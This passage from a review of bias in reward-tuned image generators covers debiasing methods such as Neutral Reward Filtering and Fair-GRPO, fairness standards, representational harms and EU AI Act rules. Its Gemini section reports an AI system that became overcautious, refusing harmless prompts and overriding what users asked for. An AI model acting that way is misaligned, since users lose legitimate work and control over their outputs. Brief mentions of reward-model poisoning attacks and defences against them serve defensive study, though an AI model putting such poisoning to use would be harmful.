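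The projection can also remove useful information. In the same example, suppose making a picture sharper adds 1 to the first feature. This raised the reward by 1 before the projection but raises it by only 0.4 afterward, because sharpness partly overlaps with the gender direction. Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions, so removing a few directions should usually lose much less useful information.

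Some bias can also survive because the direction that best separates two groups isn't always the direction in which their average features differ. A reward model with a nonlinear scoring network may also use information that a linear probe doesn't detect.

In experiments on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method restored most of the race and gender entropy lost during tuning. Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread across groups. The method also preserved image quality, as measured by other reward models, and how well pictures matched their prompts. But restoring entropy only brings back the untuned generator's mix, which may itself be lopsided. For example, if tuning raises the share of men from 90% to 98%, recovering 80% of the lost entropy lowers that share only to about 92%.

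A prompt that names a group creates a harder problem. If the prompt is "a woman baking", a reward without gender information can't penalise a picture of a man. The generator may still follow the prompt because of its earlier training. If few test prompts name a group, a failure could go unnoticed in average prompt-matching scores.

One solution is to apply the correction selectively. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses a gate to control whether each query's reward includes a balancing term. When the gate is closed, the reward depends only on how well the text and image match. A similar gate could let an image reward still depend on gender when the prompt specifies it, though it would also introduce errors.

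### Rewarding a balanced set of pictures

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, change the generator directly with a method called Fair-GRPO. It generates a group of N pictures for a prompt, and a classifier labels the gender, age group and race of the person in each. If N₍k₎ of the pictures fall into category k, each of them gets the reward

log((N − N₍k₎) / N₍k₎)

In a group of 16 pictures with 14 men and 2 women, each picture of a woman gets +1.95 and each picture of a man gets −1.95. With eight of each, every reward is zero. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average over categories so that an even split again gives zero. It then adds the rewards for the three attributes.

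The reward consists only of these fairness terms, and a penalty for drifting from the original generator protects image quality. A developer who also wants to raise a human-preference score would have to combine the two rewards, and the experiment doesn't show how strong the fairness terms would then need to be to overcome a biased reward model.

Chen and colleagues measured variety with an index from 0 to 1. The index combines how evenly gender, age and race are distributed for neutral prompts and for prompts that tend to evoke stereotypes, such as "a professional person".

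| | SD 3.5 Medium, before | SD 3.5 Medium, after | SD 1.5, before | SD 1.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0.788 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.732 | 0.822 | 0.671 | 0.859 |
| Near-worst stereotype prompts | 0.371 | 0.558 | 0.640 | 0.723 |
| Match with prompt (CLIP) | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| PickScore | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 5.76 |

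Fair-GRPO barely changed the quality scores. Fine-tuning SD 3.5 Medium on a dataset of real and generated faces raised the index less, to 0.619, and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.34. Results on the stereotype prompts were still far from balanced after Fair-GRPO. For gender alone, the rise from 0.371 to 0.558 on these prompts would correspond to a shift from a 93-to-7 split to an 87-to-13 split.

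The classifier got all three attributes right in 89.7% of test pictures. It supplies both the training reward and the labels for the index, so some of the improvement could come from pictures that suit the classifier. Chen and colleagues take the steady rise of the index during training as evidence against this, but a separate classifier or human judges would be a better check.

The method also balances each attribute separately. For example, a group of eight White men and eight Black women has an even gender split but no White women or Black men. The experiments covered only images that each showed one person, and the classifier put Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others". Training used six high-end consumer graphics cards and a classifier built from about 120,000 labelled images.

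Fair-GRPO can target a mix other than an even split, but somebody has to choose that mix. It also needs prompts that don't specify the attribute, because the same reward would favour pictures of men for "a female doctor" whenever most of the pictures correctly showed women. Like BadReward, it can only reinforce the kinds of images the generator already produces.

### Which remedies have faced an attacker?

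The two defences against false labels are the only ones in the table below that researchers tested against deliberate poisoning. The figures for these two defences measure divergence from a clean model, so lower is better.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What the developer must know | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-noise loss | careless labels | share of wrong labels | random flips: 0.041 to 0.010 | targeted flips: 0.289 to 1.079 |
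| Trimming and penalty | chosen label flips | upper limit on flips | targeted flips: 0.289 to 0.118 | 0.069 on clean data |
| Prefix augmentation | identity stated in text | the attribute | gaps between named groups near zero | little accuracy lost; up to four times the pairs |
| Fidelity instructions | attractiveness bias in labels | the attribute | simulated lead: 131 to 117 Elo | not measured |
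| Score correction | attractiveness bias in scores | the attribute and a way to measure it | average correlation: 0.22 to 0.05 | small changes to scores |
| Neutral Reward Filtering | race and gender bias in CLIP-based rewards | the attributes | most of the lost entropy restored | quality and prompt match preserved |
| Fair-GRPO | uneven gender, age and race in pictures | the attributes and the desired mix | index: 0.52 to 0.68 | aesthetic score: 5.79 to 5.76; extra training |

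None of these remedies requires the developer to know the attacker's trigger. Neutral Reward Filtering and Fair-GRPO might therefore weaken BadReward's attack on "attractive lady", because skin colour is closely related to an attribute that both handle. Fair-GRPO would probably need similar prompts in its training set. Neither method would counter the attack involving bald CEOs unless the developer had thought to include baldness as an attribute.

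## Who is harmed, and against what standard?

A biased reward can affect the groups that an image generator leaves out or demeans, the people who look at its pictures, and the users whose prompts it overrides. Researchers have much better evidence that the outputs are biased than that these outputs hurt anyone. They also disagree about what an unbiased output would be, and a generator that meets one standard can fail another.

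### Six harms

Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, sorted the ways in which image-tagging software can misrepresent people. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) summarises their five types:

- erasing: failing to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group
- stereotyping: repeating oversimplified beliefs that support a social hierarchy
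- demeaning: presenting a group as lower in status or less deserving of respect
- reifying: presenting the link between a group and a certain look as natural, when it depends on history and culture
- denying self-identification: putting people into identity categories without their consent

Tagging software erases Muslims, for example, if it doesn't tag people wearing hijabs as "person". An image generator can do something similar by never drawing people wearing hijabs.

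These types don't cover software that works worse for some people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and lists five broad categories of harm, including representational harm and quality-of-service harm, which includes worse performance for some groups. The table matches six effects of biased rewards and generators to these categories.

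| Effect | Closest type of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A group disappears when the prompt names none | erasing | no Black people in T2V-Turbo's videos of "a person" |
| Jobs go to the expected gender | stereotyping | reward scores that broadly follow US employment |
| Pictures become sexualised | demeaning | PickScore: up 19 points for women, 7 for men |
| Faces converge on one standard of beauty | erasing, loosely | four of five reward models favour attractive faces most |
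| Speakers of a dialect get worse results | quality of service | reward models 4 points less accurate on African American Language |
| The generator overrides the prompt | quality of service, if some groups suffer more | attractive faces for "an unattractive face" |

Preference tuning probably isn't the main cause of the first effect. Cai and colleagues found no recognisable Black, Indian or Southeast Asian people when they gave T2V-Turbo prompts that said only "a person". But VideoCrafter2, the generator T2V-Turbo was built from, already showed no Indian or Southeast Asian people and very few Black people.

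Sexualised pictures fit the taxonomy better. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) lists objectifying people, or reducing them to a physical attribute or behaviour, as a way of demeaning them. The beauty standard fits least well, because plain-looking people aren't usually considered a social group. Still, if tuning makes nearly every face young and attractive, older and plainer people will rarely appear in the pictures.

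### Are people hurt?

Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. By that definition, a lopsided set of pictures is only a possible cause of harm. Speech act theory, by contrast, separates what a statement does from its effect on the audience. On that view, "All nurses are women" stereotypes nurses even if nobody believes it. Pictures are harder to judge this way, because a single picture of a male doctor doesn't stereotype anyone, though a thousand pictures of doctors with hardly any women among them might.

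The most direct evidence of an effect on viewers comes from a preregistered, randomised survey experiment in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024). Seeing an inclusive set of AI-generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, while seeing a non-inclusive set increased them. There was no evidence that labelling the faces as AI-generated changed these effects, so a label may not protect viewers.

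A survey can't show whether people would go on to treat a doctor or a job applicant differently. The experiment also didn't involve a reward model. A test of the whole process would show viewers pictures that the same generator made before and after preference tuning.

Evidence about body image is weaker. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* reports a survey of 302 children in Mexico. Average body satisfaction was 3.0 among children with low exposure to generative AI, 2.7 with medium exposure and 2.1 with high exposure. The survey can't show that exposure lowered satisfaction, because children who dislike their looks may be more drawn to tools that change them. The published statistics are also inconsistent, since the paper reports that exposure accounts for 9% of the variation in satisfaction, but its averages and standard deviations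 imply about 17%.

*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a systematic review, describes two surveys that covered 780 users of AI beauty filters and have the same weakness. These studies also look at altered pictures of oneself, which may affect people differently from pictures of invented strangers.

Experiments with other images are better evidence of cause, but their results are mixed. *Your fitness-sharing is a reminder for my poor body* found in a randomised experiment that women who saw fitness pictures emphasising appearance reported lower body esteem than women who saw travel pictures. Pictures that showed only running performance had no significant effect. *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* found no change in any of its three groups (308 participants in total). The effect of beautiful AI-generated faces may therefore depend on whether a picture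 draws attention to looks.

Harm to users can be easier to establish. If someone asks for a plain face and gets a beautiful one, the picture is evidence of the failure. The dialect results are less direct evidence, because Mire and colleagues measured how reward models rank answers, not the answers that users receive.

### Four standards

Whether an image generator is biased depends on the standard the auditor uses for comparison, so even a perfect count of who appears in its pictures is not enough to decide.

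The argument for showing each group equally often is that the prompt "a person" gives no reason to draw one group more than another, so any imbalance must come from the generator. AlDahoul and colleagues call equal representation perhaps the most intuitive target. They fine-tuned 12 versions of SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the system choose among them at random. The same method can produce any other mix.

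Cai and colleagues use an even gender split as "a diagnostic benchmark for controlled bias auditing", not as a claim about the real world. They note that the actual split may legitimately vary by activity, region and culture.

People who prefer real-world shares want pictures to describe the world accurately. They might argue that if hardly any firefighters are women, a generator that makes half of them women is misleading. But it is hard to decide which part of the world to match. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that users may object when a group is rarer in the pictures than in their own society, but a generator's users live in many societies. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared reward scores with US employment figures, which may be a poor guide elsewhere. Current shares can also reflect past discrimination, and a generator that copies them may help preserve it.

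An image generator can match its training data without matching the world, and generators don't reliably match their training data either. Men and women were equally common in a sample of 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the dataset used to train SDXL, but men made up 65% of SDXL's pictures of "a person".

The third standard is what the user asked for. Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the reward only when the user requests it. Under the same rule for gender, the reward model would favour pictures of women for the prompt "a female doctor" but ignore gender for "a doctor". This protects users' control over their pictures, but it doesn't determine who should appear when they don't specify.

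Variety concerns the whole set of outputs. Cai and colleagues measure it with Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs show people from different groups:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here pᵢ is the share of group i. An even split among seven ethnic groups gives a score of 0.86. The four video generators that Cai and colleagues tested averaged between 0.03 and 0.13.

Supporters of variety can also ask for differences within a group. AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. A generator could draw the right number of Middle Eastern men and still stereotype them in this way.

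### One doctor, four answers

When AlDahoul and colleagues prompted SDXL for pictures of doctors, about 90% showed men. Suppose that 60% of doctors in the user's country are men, and compare three imaginary generators. For the prompt "a doctor", the first draws men 90% of the time and the second 60%, but both draw a woman when the prompt specifies one. The third draws men and women equally often, even for "a female doctor".

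| Standard | 90% men | 60% men | Always half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | fails | fails | passes |
| The country's shares | fails | passes | fails |
| The user's stated wish | passes | passes | fails |
| Variety for "a doctor" (maximum 0.50) | 0.18, low | 0.48, high | 0.50, highest |

No generator can meet both of the first two standards unless the country's doctors are evenly split between men and women. The second generator would also fail in a country where 70% of doctors are women, although its pictures would be the same. Its variety score would not reveal the problem, because a set of pictures with 60% men and a set with 60% women both score 0.48.

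The standards also require different reward models. With β = 1, moving a generator from 90% men to equal shares takes a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of women, as calculated earlier, and moving it to 60% men takes a gap of 1.79. The user's-wish standard requires no gap for "a doctor", so a reward model can meet it fully while 90% of the pictures still show men.

### When a correction goes too far

A dispute over Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024 shows what can happen when a correction ignores the prompt. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or the founding fathers of the United States, some of the pictures showed Black or Asian people in those roles. Some critics accused Google of falsifying history, and others of bias against White people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

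Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan still defended variety as a default, since someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people.

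Gemini varied the people in its pictures even when the prompt's context determined who should appear. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't name a race, but the date and country make some pictures misleading. Developers therefore need a way to distinguish such context from a stereotype that only suggests who should appear.

Google didn't blame a reward model, so the case is evidence about over-correction in general, not about preference data. But a reward for balanced groups, such as the one in Fair-GRPO, could cause the same mistake if a developer applied it to prompts about history.

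### Sorting people who don't exist

Checking for equal shares, real-world shares or variety requires sorting the people in the pictures into groups. The people in generated pictures have no identity to report, so a classifier can only measure which group they resemble. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that this risks reinforcing the idea that race and gender are fixed and visible. In their study, "perceived" race means a model's classification of the picture, which may differ from a person's.

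The choice of categories also affects the results. Abdel Magid and colleagues used four racial groups, AlDahoul and colleagues six, and Cai and colleagues seven. The two larger schemes have an Indian category, but in the smallest, a picture of a man who looks Indian must be classified as Asian, Black, Latino or White. Cai and colleagues include "non-binary person" among their gender categories, but their video classifiers can only output "man" or "woman". Their audit therefore can't detect whether non-binary people are missing, and it labels any who are present as either men or women.

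Sorting people by appearance is easier to defend when the question is how pictures affect viewers, because viewers also respond to appearance. The classifier's labels still have to match the ones people would give. Cai and colleagues found that the models' labels matched the majority of human annotators in 99.0% of cases for gender but only 83.3% for ethnicity. A developer who refuses to sort people avoids these errors but can't tell whether a group has disappeared from the pictures.

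### Does intent matter to those affected?

A woman who is shown only pictures of male doctors sees the same thing whether an attacker or sincere annotators caused the bias. A well-intentioned correction also does harm if it goes too far and leaves men out.

Intent can still matter in other ways. Learning that someone chose to demean your group may itself be an injury, and a deliberate attacker can also single out a small group. When the skew comes from carelessness, the people harmed are more likely to have a complaint against a developer who could have checked the data and didn't.

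### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act treats biased data and poisoned data separately. Its rules on bias, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, apply to high-risk AI systems whatever the cause of the bias. Developers must examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The rules also cover labelling and developers' assumptions about what their data measure. For preference data, one such assumption is that a click reflects quality.

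A different provision covers attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, security measures for high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or of pretrained components. This wording appears to cover altered images with correct labels, since it doesn't require any label to be false. A poisoned reward model that a developer downloads could count as a pretrained component.

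The article doesn't specify how much poisoned data a defence must catch. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and some AI in regulated products. A generator that only makes illustrations would normally fall outside both articles. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, explains that the security requirement applies to a whole system and that a model alone isn't one. On that reading, the duty falls on the company that builds a reward model into a high-risk system, not on someone who only publishes the model.

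Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before the new dates generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias and reduce it (Article 10); guard against poisoning (Article 15) | providers of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
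| The same two articles | providers of high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
| No AI-made intimate images of identifiable people without consent | providers and users of AI systems | 2 December 2026 |

The new regulation also lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. Such data could help a developer check whether annotators from different groups have different preferences. The permission already covers systems that aren't high-risk, but it comes with strict safeguards and doesn't oblige their developers to look for bias.

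The ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, and the regulation explicitly excludes nude images that don't depict an identifiable person. A generator that undresses invented women more often than invented men would therefore not break this ban. Article 10 would apply only if it were part of a high-risk system.
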